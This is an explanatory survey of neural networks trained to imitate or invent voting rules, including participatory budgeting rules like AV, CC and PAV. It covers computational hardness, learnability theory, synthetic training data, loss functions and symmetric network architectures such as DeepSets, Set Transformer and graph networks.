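# Neural networks as voting rules: imitating known rules, inventing new ones, and moving from small elections to large ones

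## Voting rules, and what it means for a network to learn one

A voting rule is a procedure that turns ballots into an outcome, which may be one winner, a committee, or a list of projects for a city to fund. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, political scientists and computer scientists, studies how these rules behave. For most of its history, people wrote down a rule first and then worked out its properties. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of researchers has instead trained neural networks on examples of ballots and outcomes until the networks can produce outcomes on their own. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, and training adjusts them. A trained network that takes in ballots and outputs winners is a learned rule.

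Much of the interest in learned voting rules rests on the claim that networks trained on small elections also work on larger ones. In *Learning Aggregation Rules in Participatory Budgeting*, Fairstein, Vilenchik and Gal (2024) trained networks on artificial elections with fewer than a thousand voters, ran them on real budget votes from Warsaw with up to 10,000 voters, and concluded that what the networks had learned carried over. Judging that claim requires knowing what the rules are, which of them are difficult to compute, and what it means for a network to learn one.

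### Ballots, seats and budgets

A ranking ballot lists the candidates from best to worst. An approval ballot only marks the candidates a voter finds acceptable. Lackner and Skowron (2020), in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, point out that approval ballots require far less mental effort from voters. Approval ballots also leave out information. A blank beside a name may mean indifference or opposition, and a voter cannot indicate that two candidates would work well together. Researchers can turn a ranking into an approval ballot by approving the top few names, but they cannot recover the ranking from the approvals. All the ballots in an election together form its profile.

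Elections can fill one seat or several. In participatory budgeting, the candidates are public projects, each with its own cost, and residents vote to choose a set whose total cost fits a fixed budget. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, trace the practice to Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989, and report that most countries now have some version of it. In a typical round, residents propose projects, the municipality draws up a shortlist with a cost for each, residents vote, and the municipality later reports on what it has built. Shortlists can be long. Warsaw's 2023 municipal vote had 138 projects. Many of these votes use approval ballots.

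A bundle is the set of projects a rule chooses. If every project costs 1 and the budget is a whole number *k*, a bundle is a committee with *k* seats. Committee elections are therefore a special case of participatory budgeting, so a rule that can handle costs can also elect a committee.

### Six rules for one winner

Six rules for electing a single winner from ranked ballots recur in the experiments. The first five definitions follow *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021).

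- Plurality elects the candidate with the most first places.
- Borda gives a candidate *m* − 1 points for a first place among *m* candidates, *m* − 2 for a second place and so on down to 0, and elects the candidate with the most points.
- Copeland compares the candidates two at a time and elects the one who wins the most of these head-to-head contests.
- Maximin takes each candidate's worst head-to-head result and elects the candidate whose worst result is the least bad.
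- Kemeny finds the ranking of all candidates that agrees with the voters' pairwise preferences as often as possible, and elects whoever stands first in it.
- Single transferable vote, with one seat, strikes out the candidate with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats until somebody has a majority.

Single transferable vote also has a committee version, which *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) includes in its comparison of committee rules. In the paper's version, with *n* voters and *k* seats, a candidate needs more than *n*/(*k* + 1) votes to win a seat, and any surplus passes to other candidates.

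The rules can disagree even with only nine voters. Suppose four voters rank A over B over C, three rank C over B over A, and two rank B over C over A. Plurality elects A, who has four first places. Single transferable vote eliminates B, whose two ballots go to C, and C then beats A by five to four. The other four rules all elect B, who has 11 Borda points against 8 each for A and C, and beats A by five to four and C by six to three in head-to-head contests. Someone training a network on these ballots could therefore label A, B or C as the correct winner, depending on the rule.

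Plurality and Borda are scoring rules, which assign a fixed number of points to each position on a ballot. Copeland, maximin and Kemeny depend on comparisons between pairs of candidates. This difference affects how easily a machine can learn them.

### Three rules for several projects

For approval ballots the central rules are approval voting (AV), Chamberlin-Courant (CC) and proportional approval voting (PAV). Write Aᵢ for the set of projects that voter *i* approves, B for a bundle that fits the budget, and |Aᵢ ∩ B| for the number of projects in the bundle that voter *i* approves. Each rule gives every affordable bundle a score, summed over all voters, and picks the bundle with the highest score:

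- AV: Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ B|
- CC: Σᵢ min(1, |Aᵢ ∩ B|)
- PAV: Σᵢ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/|Aᵢ ∩ B|), where a voter with no approved project in the bundle adds 0

The formulas differ only in how many points they give for the second and later winning projects that a voter approves. AV gives a full point for each. CC gives nothing for them, so the score is the number of voters who get at least one project they approve. PAV lies between the two, giving half a point for the second project and a third of a point for the third. Rules that use a fixed list of weights for the first project, the second and so on are called Thiele rules.

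An example from Lackner and Skowron separates all three. It has 100 voters, five candidates and three seats. Sixty-six voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, 33 approve only *d*, and one approves only *e*. Because *a*, *b* and *c* have identical support, the ten possible committees reduce to four types.

| Committee | AV score | CC score | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a, b, c* | **198** | 66 | 121 |
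| *a, b, d* | 165 | 99 | **132** |
| *a, b, e* | 133 | 67 | 100 |
| *a, d, e* | 100 | **100** | 100 |

AV gives all three seats to the majority, since *a*, *b* and *c* have 66 approvals each, and leaves 34 voters with nobody. CC elects *a*, *d* and *e*, which represents every voter but gives a single person as many seats as a bloc of 66. PAV elects *a*, *b* and *d*, which gives about two-thirds of the voters two-thirds of the seats. PAV and CC each have other tied committees because *a*, *b* and *c* have the same supporters. Lackner and Skowron reasonably call all three committees sensible. Which one to choose depends on what the election is for.

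Prices can change the result. Suppose the five candidates are projects, the budget is 3, and *d* now costs 2 while everything else still costs 1. The bundle *a*, *b*, *d* now costs 4, which is over budget. PAV picks *a*, *b*, *c* with a score of 121, because the best affordable bundle containing *d* is the pair *a*, *d*, which scores 99. CC picks that pair, which reaches 99 voters but drops the supporter of *e*. Under PAV, 33 voters have lost their only project even though no ballot has changed. A network meant to imitate these rules on city budgets therefore needs the costs as input along with the votes.

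### Which rules are hard to compute

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also give fast methods for many other problems that researchers have tried and failed for decades to solve quickly. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

AV is easy to compute for a committee, since one only counts approvals and takes the top *k* candidates. With costs, the task becomes a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited capacity. Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, but the difficulty depends on values that can be extremely large. Under AV, a project's value is its number of approvals, which cannot exceed the number of voters. Faliszewski and Talmon (2018) use this bound in *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* to get a fast, exact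 algorithm. It goes through the projects one by one and keeps a table of the lowest cost at which some selection from the projects so far collects *z* approvals in total, for each number *z*. When the algorithm reaches a new project with *s* approvals and cost *c*, leaving the project out keeps the old cost for *z*, while including it costs *c* plus the old entry for *z* − *s*. The algorithm records the smaller of the two. At the end, the largest *z* whose cost is within the budget gives the winning bundle.

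With *n* voters and *m* projects, the table has at most *m* × *nm* cells. For 3,000 voters and 36 projects, about the average of the Warsaw votes that Fairstein and colleagues used, that is fewer than four million cells, which an ordinary laptop can handle easily. The result depends on counting approvals. Faliszewski and Talmon show that if a voter's satisfaction is instead the amount of money spent on projects the voter approves, the problem becomes NP-hard even with a single voter, though only in a mild sense that still allows fast methods when the sums of money are small.

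CC and PAV are NP-hard even when all costs are equal. Under AV each project adds a fixed number of points, but under CC and PAV its contribution depends on which other funded projects its supporters approve of, so the total can't be found by scoring each project separately. With equal costs, CC is the same as maximum coverage, the problem of choosing *k* sets that together contain as many elements as possible. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) proved that PAV is NP-hard. Lassota (2026), in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules*, gives fast algorithms for some special cases, including the one where no candidate has more than two supporters. That case doesn't cover city budget votes, where a project may have hundreds of supporters.

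Kemeny is the only one of the six one-winner rules whose computational hardness affects these experiments. Finding its winner is NP-hard, and generating the correct answers took so much computation that Anil and Bao had to limit their Kemeny elections to ten candidates, compared with as many as 29 for the other rules.

An NP-hard voting rule can still be computed exactly in practice. Faliszewski and Talmon write their budgeting rules as integer linear programs, a standard form of optimisation problem, and solve them exactly with commercial software. Fairstein and colleagues also had exact CC and PAV outcomes for their Warsaw votes, which they needed to score their networks.

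### Imitation and invention

A researcher can train a network to copy a known rule, called the target rule, or train it towards a goal without specifying which rule it should learn. Anil and Bao use the same procedure for both. Their program draws random utilities, which are numbers for how much each voter would value each candidate's victory. It then converts these into rankings and assigns the election a correct winner. The network predicts a winner from the rankings alone, and the program adjusts the weights to make a wrong prediction less likely next time. For imitation, the correct winner is the candidate the target rule elects on those rankings. For invention, what Anil and Bao call an oracle uses the hidden utilities to pick the candidate with the highest social welfare, for instance the highest sum of utilities.

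The oracle is not a voting rule, because it uses voters' utilities, which real ballots do not contain. A network that sees only rankings cannot always match the oracle, but it can learn to choose as well as the rankings allow. The procedure it learns may not match any rule that anyone has written down.

There are other ways to invent a rule. Fairstein and colleagues mixed examples solved by AV with examples solved by CC, sometimes including the same election twice with different answers, and obtained a compromise between the two rules. Caiata and colleagues trained networks to elect committees that violate fewer axioms, which are properties that theorists require of a rule on every possible profile. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) rewarded the network directly for the welfare its choices produce, instead of giving it a correct winner to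 imitate.

Imitating a rule and inventing one need different tests. For an imitation, one can count how often the network agrees with the target rule, at least where there are no ties. An invented rule has no target to match, so the test is how far it achieves its goal and what it gives up to do so. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of the field, that a network can match a rule's outcomes on typical elections and still lack the properties that define the rule, so high agreement is limited evidence that the network has learned it. A designer can build some basic properties into the network itself, such as treating all voters alike (anonymity) and all candidates alike (neutrality).

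### Why anyone would want a learned rule

Speed is the most practical reason. A trained network needs only one pass through its layers to output a winner, however hard the target rule is to compute. This does not help with AV, which is already fast, and it does not seem pressing for a city that votes once a year and can run a solver overnight. Making the training examples also still requires solving thousands of elections under the target rule. The argument is strongest where similar elections recur constantly and need immediate answers, as in the real-time strategy games and wireless sensor networks that Fairstein and colleagues mention.

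Fairstein and colleagues put more weight on goals that organisers cannot express as a formula. Suppose a planner wants the winning projects to cluster around two points on a line, at equal distances on either side of the centre. That goal is simple to write as a formula. On a map, it is less clear whether the two points should become four points or a circle, or how the formula should weigh a good location against a high price. They propose that organisers instead show the network outcomes they like. The idea is attractive, but the experiments do not yet test it. The 30,000 examples for the compromise rule came from AV and CC, which both have formulas, and no committee would fill in that many by hand. They leave trials with human participants to future work.

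The remaining reason is that a learned rule may serve voters better than the known ones. In Anil and Bao's simulations, the networks identified the candidate with the highest welfare more often than plurality, Borda, Copeland or maximin did. The case for inventing rules is weaker when welfare means the sum of voters' utilities, because the best rule on average is already known. It is a scoring rule in which each position is worth the average utility of the candidates whom voters put there, and a network can at most equal it. The case is stronger when the welfare measure also penalises inequality between voters. Anil and Bao know of no result that identifies the best rule for that measure, and one of their networks found the best candidate in 66% of elections, against 58% for Borda, the best of the classical rules.

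### From learnability theory to neural networks

Researchers studied whether voting rules can be learned from examples before they trained networks to do it. According to Anil and Bao, *The Learnability of Voting Rules* (Procaccia, Zohar, Peleg and Rosenschein, 2009) showed that scoring rules can be learned efficiently from examples, while rules based on pairwise comparisons can require a number of examples that grows exponentially. For committees, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2021) found in *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* that a modest number of examples contains enough information, but that extracting it is computationally hard. Even deciding whether any rule in the family they study would elect a given committee is intractable. Neither result rules out a network that does well on ordinary elections without a guarantee. The early networks could only read elections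 of one fixed size. In 2021, Anil and Bao lifted that limit for the number of voters in one-winner elections with complete rankings, and in 2024 Fairstein and colleagues adapted their design to approval ballots, costs and budgets. Since then the emphasis has moved from copying rules towards designing them. Caiata and colleagues brought in axioms for committees in 2025, and in 2026 Li and colleagues presented a network that accepts any number of candidates as well as voters and trains against simulated strategic voters. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026) also design rules in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, but they have a language model write budgeting rules as computer programs, keep the ones that do best on welfare and fairness, and ask for new variants. On more than 600 real budget votes, the resulting rules generally achieved higher welfare than existing proportional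 rules at a similar level of fairness. Because each rule is code, a city council could have someone read it.

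## Making the training examples and choosing what to penalise

Imitation requires thousands of solved elections, and real votes are too scarce to supply them. Fairstein and colleagues had only 130 elections from Warsaw and kept them all for testing.

Their program draws an election at random, uses a solver to find the winning bundle under the target rule, and stores the ballots, the project costs and that bundle. The ballots form a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each voter and a column for each project. The costs are fractions of the budget, so the budget is always 1 and a small town's vote can look the same as a large city's. Fairstein and colleagues made 60,000 such examples. Storing them makes sense for CC and PAV, where finding each outcome requires running an exact solver.

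For one-winner rules, Anil and Bao generate new elections throughout training instead of using a stored set. Each election has 2 to 99 voters, and each voter's utilities come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. One setting controls whether a voter puts nearly everything on one candidate or spreads the shares almost evenly. This setting makes no difference for imitation, because the target rule uses only rankings, and the draw treats all candidates alike, so every ranking is equally likely. The networks that copy Borda or Copeland therefore train on elections where voters rank the candidates completely at random and no candidate is favoured in advance.

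### Four families of synthetic elections

Fairstein and colleagues drew their elections from four families.

| Family | Voters in training | Examples | The choice it presents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 20–100 | 30,000 | Many projects with different prices and overlapping support |
| One vs. Many | 203–909 | 10,000 | One expensive project or several cheap ones |
| Trade-Off AV | 16–240 | 10,000 | Everything for the largest group, or something for each group |
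| Trade-Off CC | 9–120 | 10,000 | Projects that many voters share, or projects with one supporter each |

The Euclidean family most resembles a city. Voters and 20 to 50 projects are points on a square map, and each voter approves the nearest projects. The program decides separately for voters and projects whether to spread the points evenly or cluster them around the centre. A voter approves either any number of projects up to three-quarters of the list, or a number close to a third, two-fifths or half of it. Costs follow one of three patterns: all prices equally likely, many cheap projects with a few expensive ones, or prices clustered around half the budget. This family got half of the training set because these choices give 24 combinations, and the program also varies how dense the centre is.

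Some of these elections are odd because the budget can be as low as 10,000 while prices run up to 100,000. With all prices equally likely, about nine in ten projects would then cost more than the whole budget.

The other three families are more like puzzles. In One vs. Many, two to five small projects together use up the budget, and each has 100 supporters drawn at random from a shared pool of 100 voters per small project. A large project takes the whole budget and has its own separate supporters. With three small projects, the pool has 300 voters and the projects collect 300 approvals. Their supporters overlap, so on average they reach about 211 different people and have a PAV score of about 254. The large project scores one point per supporter under every rule. A network has to find from the ballots how many supporters the large project needs before each rule prefers it: more than 300 for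 AV, about 254 for PAV and about 211 for CC. If it has 230 supporters, CC funds it and the other two rules do not.

In Trade-Off AV, the voters fall into *m* groups, and each group approves *m* projects that nobody else approves. The budget covers exactly *m* projects, and one group is larger than the rest. With four groups, one of 25 voters and three of 10, AV funds all four of the large group's projects, which have 100 approvals in total but from only 25 voters. CC funds one project per group, for a total of 55 approvals from all 55 voters. PAV funds two projects for the large group and one each for two of the small groups.

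Trade-Off CC has one bloc of voters who all approve the same *n* projects, another *n* voters outside the bloc, and a budget for *n* projects. The paper says the outside voters all approve the same single project, but the published scores don't fit that description. CC would keep about 97% of the highest possible number of approvals, whereas the reported average is 16.5%. The scores do fit a version in which each outside voter approves a different project. With a bloc of 15 and ten outside voters, AV then funds the bloc's ten projects, for a total of 150 approvals. CC funds one of the bloc's projects and nine that have one supporter each, so 24 voters get a project they approve, but the total is only 24 approvals. PAV makes the same choice as AV, because even the bloc's tenth project adds 15/10 = 1.5 points, while an outside voter's project adds 1. The voter numbers are also inconsistent,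 since the parameters in the text allow 6 to 72 voters, while the paper's summary of the datasets lists 9 to 120 for training. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the original code to resolve both discrepancies.

All projects cost the same in the two Trade-Off families, and One vs. Many has only two prices. A network can therefore learn to weigh finely graded prices against support only from the Euclidean half.

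### Two ways to penalise a wrong answer

The network gives each project a number between 0 and 1, where a high number means the project should be funded. The network is trained to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad its output is. Fairstein and colleagues tried two kinds of loss.

Implicit training compares the output with the solver's bundle. Write *q*ⱼ for the network's output on project *j*, and let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the solver funded the project and 0 if it did not. The loss is the cross-entropy, whose usual form for outputs of this kind is

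H = −Σⱼ [*y*ⱼ ln *q*ⱼ + (1 − *y*ⱼ) ln(1 − *q*ⱼ)]

A funded project with an output of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with an output of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The formula doesn't depend on the rule, so the same code can train a network to imitate AV, CC, PAV or a committee's hand-picked outcomes.

Cross-entropy doesn't account for how much a mistake matters. Replacing a winning project with one that has a single approval fewer incurs the same penalty as choosing a project nobody wants. Anil and Bao acknowledge the same weakness in their own training. Cross-entropy also penalises the network for choosing a bundle that ties with the solver's.

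Explicit training scores the output directly. Let *t*ᵢ be the sum of the outputs for the projects that voter *i* approves. If every output is exactly 0 or 1, *t*ᵢ is the number of funded projects the voter likes. Let *s* be the highest total of approvals any affordable bundle can collect, and *r* the highest number of voters any affordable bundle can reach. The two losses are

welfare loss = |1 − (Σᵢ *t*ᵢ)/*s*|

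representation loss = |1 − (Σᵢ σ(*t*ᵢ))/*r*|, with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6*t*))

The welfare loss is the difference between the output's AV score and the best score possible within the budget, *s*, as a share of *s*. Fairstein and colleagues take the absolute value because an output that breaks the budget can score above *s*. A low loss does not guarantee a good affordable bundle, because costs enter the formula only through *s*. Suppose two projects each cost the whole budget and have 100 and 60 supporters, with no overlap. Outputs of 1 and 0 give a total of 100 and a loss of zero. Outputs of 0.4 and 1 give the same total (40 + 60) and the same loss, although the network now gives the worse project the higher output.

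Training uses the slope of the loss to adjust the weights, but a voter's CC score has no useful slope because it jumps from 0 to 1 with the first funded project. The representation loss therefore replaces the jump with a steep curve, a shifted sigmoid σ. It gives a voter 0.05 for no funded project, 0.5 for an output of one half, 0.95 for one project and 0.9999 for two. Fairstein and colleagues chose the constants 3 and 6 after testing a few candidates. The result is close to CC but not identical, since a voter's second project still adds about a nineteenth as much as the first.

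Explicit training still requires a solver. It uses the best achievable score instead of the winning bundle, and for CC that score is just as hard to compute. Each goal also requires its own loss formula. Fairstein and colleagues wrote one for AV and one for CC, and trained PAV only implicitly. Explicit and implicit training can also produce different rules. A network trained implicitly on CC learns to copy everything about the solver's bundles, including how many approvals they collect, while the explicit loss rewards almost nothing except the number of people reached.

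### How many examples are enough

The standard way to study how many examples a learner needs is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner sees elections sampled from a fixed probability distribution over profiles, which can be any distribution, along with the winners chosen by an unknown target rule. The target belongs to a known family, such as all scoring rules, and the learner picks a rule from that family. Its error is the probability that the chosen rule and the target disagree on a new election from the same distribution. The aim is to find how many examples will keep the error below some ε, except with a small probability δ.

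Procaccia, Zohar and colleagues answered this for scoring rules in *The learnability of voting rules* (2009), and the nine voters from the earlier example show why the answer is favourable. Four of them rank A over B over C, three rank C over B over A, and two rank B over C over A. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place *a* points and a third place 0. Then A has 4 points, B has 2 + 7*a* and C has 3 + 2*a*. If the label is B, *a* must be at least 2/7, which rules out plurality (*a* = 0) but not Borda (*a* = 1/2). If the label is A, *a* must be at most 2/7. No value of *a* makes C win, although C wins under single transferable vote.

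Each example thus adds a few linear inequalities on the points, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, finds points that satisfy them all. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the family, which measures how many different patterns of answers its rules can produce. For scoring rules with *m* candidates, Procaccia and colleagues proved that the dimension lies between *m* − 3 and *m*. With 20 candidates and a permitted error of 1%, a learner needs at least 106 examples in the worst case. Their general formula gives a much larger number that is guaranteed to be enough, in the millions for 100 voters, but this number grows only polynomially.

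Voting trees pick a winner through pairwise comparisons, like a knockout tournament. Each candidate starts at the end of one or more branches, and the candidate a majority prefers in each pairing moves up. There are so many possible trees that the number of examples needed to learn one grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Keeping the error to 1% takes at least 3,200 examples with 20 candidates and about 105 million with 50. If the tree has a modest number of starting places, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially.

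The exponential result applies to a learner who knows only that the target is some voting tree. It does not show that learning Copeland or maximin requires exponentially many examples, and a learner who already knew that the target was Copeland would need none.

However, a small family of rules may not contain a close match to the target rule. Procaccia and colleagues show that with many voters and candidates, almost every possible voting rule agrees with even the best-matching scoring rule on at most slightly more than half of all profiles. Most of those voting rules assign winners arbitrarily and nobody would use them, and Procaccia and colleagues leave open whether scoring rules can approximate the important ones. Training a neural network avoids the restriction by searching a far larger family. Anil and Bao's networks have about ten million weights, so the numbers of training examples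 given for scoring rules and trees do not apply to them.

### Committee rules: few examples, hard computation

Caragiannis and Fehrs asked the same question about approval-based committee scoring rules. Under these rules, the points a voter gives a committee depend on how many of its members the voter approves and how many candidates the voter approves in total. AV, CC and PAV belong to this family but ignore the total. With *m* candidates and *k* seats, such a rule has on the order of *k*(*m* − *k*) adjustable numbers, or roughly 260 for 36 candidates and ten seats. That election has about 254 million possible committees, but the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in *m*, *k* and 1/ε.

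A polynomial number of examples can still be large. Caragiannis and Fehrs imagine a website that pays experts to choose the 20 best theatre performances each week for ten weeks, then learns a rule from the ten lists. With 100 performances, *k*(*m* − *k*) is 1,600, and their lower bound on the number of examples needed is proportional to this. Ten lists seem very few, although the bound is for the worst-case source of elections.

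The other obstacle is computation. To check that a rule fits one example, the learner must confirm that no other committee scores higher, and this is already hard for CC. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that the problem very probably stays hard even if the running time is allowed to grow arbitrarily fast with the number of seats, as long as it grows only polynomially with everything else. Sequential Thiele rules, which add one candidate at a time, always the one that raises the score most, are somewhat easier to fit. For these, a learner can try every order in which the members might have joined and solve one linear program for each. However, ten seats require 3.6 million linear programs, and the general problem is still NP-hard.

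The theorems in *A Linear Theory of Multi-Winner Voting* (Xia, 2025) put the dimension of the Thiele rules at *k* − 1, though a summary table in the paper gives *k* − 2. For ten seats, *k* − 1 is 9, far below the figure of about 260 for the wider family. This fits the intuition that a Thiele rule is only a short list of weights. For the wider family, Xia replaces an estimate that held up to a constant factor with an explicit upper bound.

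The gain does not translate directly into needing fewer examples. The theorem Xia uses to convert a dimension into a sufficient number of examples includes the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. A committee rule can declare any collection of committees tied, so this logarithm is roughly as large as the number of committees, which is in the hundreds of millions here. Caragiannis and Fehrs use a different conversion that avoids this term. Xia's result is therefore a better measure of how simple these rules are, but Caragiannis and Fehrs's bound is still more useful for deciding how many elections to generate.

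### Why the guarantees stop at the training source

All of these theorems measure error on new elections from the same source as the training examples. They also fix the number of candidates and, for committees, the number of seats. A list of points learned for 20 candidates has no entry for 21st place, and PAV weights learned on ten-seat committees include no value for an eleventh approved member.

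The number of voters matters too, even though a list of points applies to an electorate of any size. Suppose two scoring rules for three candidates give one point for a first place, but one gives 0.51 for a second place and the other gives 0.52. With nine voters, the two rules elect the same winner on every possible profile, so nine-voter examples cannot distinguish them, however many there are. With 49 voters, the rules can disagree. If 33 voters rank Y over X over Z and 16 rank X over Z over Y, Y has 33 points under both rules. X has 32.83 points under the first rule and loses to Y, but has 33.16 under the second and wins. Such close elections may be rare, and two rules this similar will usually agree in large electorates as well. How rare they are depends on the elections, and the theorems give no figure for it.

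Changing the source of the elections can hurt a network's performance more than changing their size. Every project in the two Trade-Off families has the same cost, so a network trained only on them could ignore costs and still make no mistakes on new elections of the same kind. On a Warsaw ballot, where one project may cost many times as much as another, it would not have learned how to choose between a cheap project and an expensive one with slightly more support.

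## A network that accepts elections of any size

The simplest neural network is the multilayer perceptron. It takes a list of numbers, computes many different weighted sums of them, and passes the results to further layers that do the same. To use one as a voting rule, a programmer writes all the ballots one after another in a single list. Anil and Bao built such a network as a baseline for elections with up to 99 voters and 29 candidates. Each ballot has 29 places, and each place is written as 29 numbers, with a 1 for the candidate ranked there and a 0 for every other candidate. The list is therefore 99 × 29 × 29 = 83,259 numbers long.

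That length sets the largest election the network can accept. Zeros can fill in for missing voters, but the input has no room for a 100th voter. Doubling the limit requires doubling the first layer, which holds nearly all of the network's ten million weights, and retraining.

The network can also treat voters differently, because each place in the list has its own weights. Suppose a tiny network scores a project as 0.9 times the first voter's approval plus 0.4 times the second voter's. The project gets 0.9 if only the first voter approves it and 0.4 if only the second does, so anonymity fails. Shuffling the ballots during training pushes such weights closer together without making them equal. Caiata and colleagues similarly rename the candidates at random in each training profile for their committee network, a multilayer perceptron. Without the renaming, one of their sources of profiles,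 which produces only a single ranking, would bias the network towards the first *k* candidates on the list. Renaming makes the training data neutral, but the trained network may still be slightly biased.

The alternative is a design that has the symmetry whatever its weights are. An and Du describe this as enforcing an axiom through the architecture. Anonymity requires the output to stay the same when voters trade places, which engineers call permutation invariance. Neutrality requires that if candidates A and B swap names, their scores swap too, which is called permutation equivariance.

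### Adding up the ballots

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed a network of the form

ρ(Σᵢ φ(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the ballot of voter *i*, φ is a small network that turns one ballot into a list of numbers, and ρ is a second network that takes the sum of these lists as input. Every ballot goes through the same φ, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so anonymity holds by construction. The sum can have any number of terms, so the same network accepts any number of voters.

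Borda fits this form directly. In the earlier nine-voter example, φ can turn each of the four ABC ballots into the points (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C, each of the three CBA ballots into (0, 1, 2) and each of the two BCA ballots into (0, 2, 1). The total is (8, 11, 8), and ρ only has to find the largest entry. For Copeland, φ would record which candidate the ballot ranks higher in each pair.

For some rules, φ must do more than copy the ballot. Suppose there are two voters and two projects. In one election, the first voter approves both projects and the second approves neither. In the other, each voter approves a different project. Each project gets one approval in both elections, but funding both projects reaches one voter in the first election and two in the second. CC depends on that difference, so φ must record combinations of approvals before the network sums over voters.

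The number of candidates is less flexible. In Anil and Bao's version, φ takes a ballot of fixed length, with zeros for missing candidates, and has separate weights for each candidate. It cannot handle a 30th candidate, and its design does not guarantee neutrality. Anil and Bao point out that one could treat the candidates as the interchangeable items instead. This would make the network neutral, but they chose to keep anonymity, which would be lost because the voters would occupy fixed places.

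### Letting ballots interact

In DeepSets, φ reads each ballot without any information about the others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, argue that this makes some problems needlessly hard, and they let the items in a set influence one another through attention. Each ballot's vector produces three new vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The new vector for ballot *i* is built from

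Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

and *d* is the length of the queries. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the values, with more weight on ballots whose keys match the query. After several such layers, the network condenses the electorate by attention pooling. The query now comes from a seed, a vector that the network learns in training, and each seed yields one summary vector of all the ballots.

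None of these steps depends on the order of the voters, so anonymity holds, and any number of voters can take part. But comparing every ballot with every other uses a lot of memory. With 10,000 voters, a single attention operation takes 100 million weights. Lee and colleagues also offer a version that needs less memory because it compares the items with a small set of learned vectors instead of with each other. In Anil and Bao's version, the candidates still occupy fixed places on the ballot, as they do in DeepSets.

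Anil and Bao's third design, the graph isomorphism network, represents each voter as a point in a graph and connects every pair of voters. Each layer replaces the vector hᵥ of voter *v* with the output of a small network applied to

(1 + ε)hᵥ + Σ hᵤ

where the sum runs over all other voters and the network learns ε. Because every voter is connected to all the rest, that sum equals the total T over all voters minus hᵥ, and the expression simplifies to εhᵥ + T. Each voter's vector therefore changes according to its own contents and a total that is the same for everyone. Zaheer and colleagues had already proposed layers of this type, so on elections the graph network is close to a deeper DeepSets. It has the same symmetries and the same limit on candidates.

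### Summarising the profile first

*DeepVoting* (Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) keeps the multilayer perceptron but changes its input. It first condenses each election into a table with *m* rows and *m* columns, where *m* is the number of candidates. The paper compares three such tables.

- The rank-frequency table records how many voters put each candidate in each position. In the nine-voter example, B has two first places, seven second places and no third places.
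- The weighted tournament records how many voters prefer each candidate to each other one. Six prefer B to C, and three prefer C to B.
- The tournament records only who wins each of these contests.

The program divides the first two tables by the number of voters. All three tables stay the same size however many people vote, and they do not record who cast which ballot, so the network is anonymous and accepts any number of voters. With 11 candidates, a table has 121 cells, and the network needs only about 100,000 weights. The number of candidates is fixed. Each cell has its own weights, so the design does not guarantee neutrality.

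The choice of table limits which rules the network can copy exactly. Plurality requires rank frequencies, Copeland requires only the tournament, and maximin requires the weighted tournament. Borda can be computed from either rank frequencies or the weighted tournament. Single transferable vote cannot be computed from any of the three, because eliminating a candidate requires knowing the next choices of that candidate's supporters. The rank-frequency table counts first and second places separately, so it does not show which second choices belong to those supporters.

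### A graph of voters and candidates

Of the designs compared here, only the graph election voting network (GEVN) of Li and colleagues has both symmetries by construction. Its graph has one node for each voter and one for each candidate, and an edge joins every voter to every candidate. The edge carries the voter's score for that candidate. For ranked ballots, the score is 1 − *r*/*m* for a candidate in position *r*. Each node is initially labeled only as a voter or a candidate.

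In each layer, one small network updates each edge's vector using that vector and the vectors of the two nodes the edge connects. A second network computes a message along each edge, and a third updates each node from the combined messages. After four layers, the program discards the voter nodes and converts the candidates' final numbers into their probabilities of winning.

The model applies the same small networks at every node and edge, so swapping two voters changes nothing and swapping two candidates swaps their probabilities. The number of weights does not depend on the size of the election, so the numbers of voters and candidates can both vary. Computation still grows with the number of voters times the number of candidates, and a city vote with 3,000 voters and 36 projects would have 108,000 edges. Li and colleagues' model elects one winner and does not include costs, but a project's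 cost could be added to its node without breaking either symmetry.

### One vector per project

Fairstein and colleagues first adapted the Set Transformer to budgets by adding the project costs to the ballots as an extra row. They saw two problems with this. The network built descriptions of voters and then had to translate them into decisions about projects, and it ran out of memory with more than a few thousand voters.

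Their solution was to move attention pooling from near the end of the network to the beginning. The revised network works in four steps:

1. Attention pooling condenses all the ballots into one vector per project.
2. The network adds each project's cost, as a share of the budget.
3. Attention layers compare the projects with one another.
4. The network gives each project a score between 0 and 1.

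With 10,000 voters and 50 projects, the pooling step compares 50 seeds with 10,000 ballots, which takes 500,000 attention weights. Each later attention operation takes 50 × 50 = 2,500, however many people vote. The revised network can handle tens of thousands of voters.

Fairstein and colleagues' network accepts at most 50 projects. They chose this cap because they think a longer list would strain voters, and they say that changing one setting raises it. However, raising it also adds weights to the network, which would need training. The cap rules out some real votes, including Warsaw's 2023 municipal vote, which had 138 projects.

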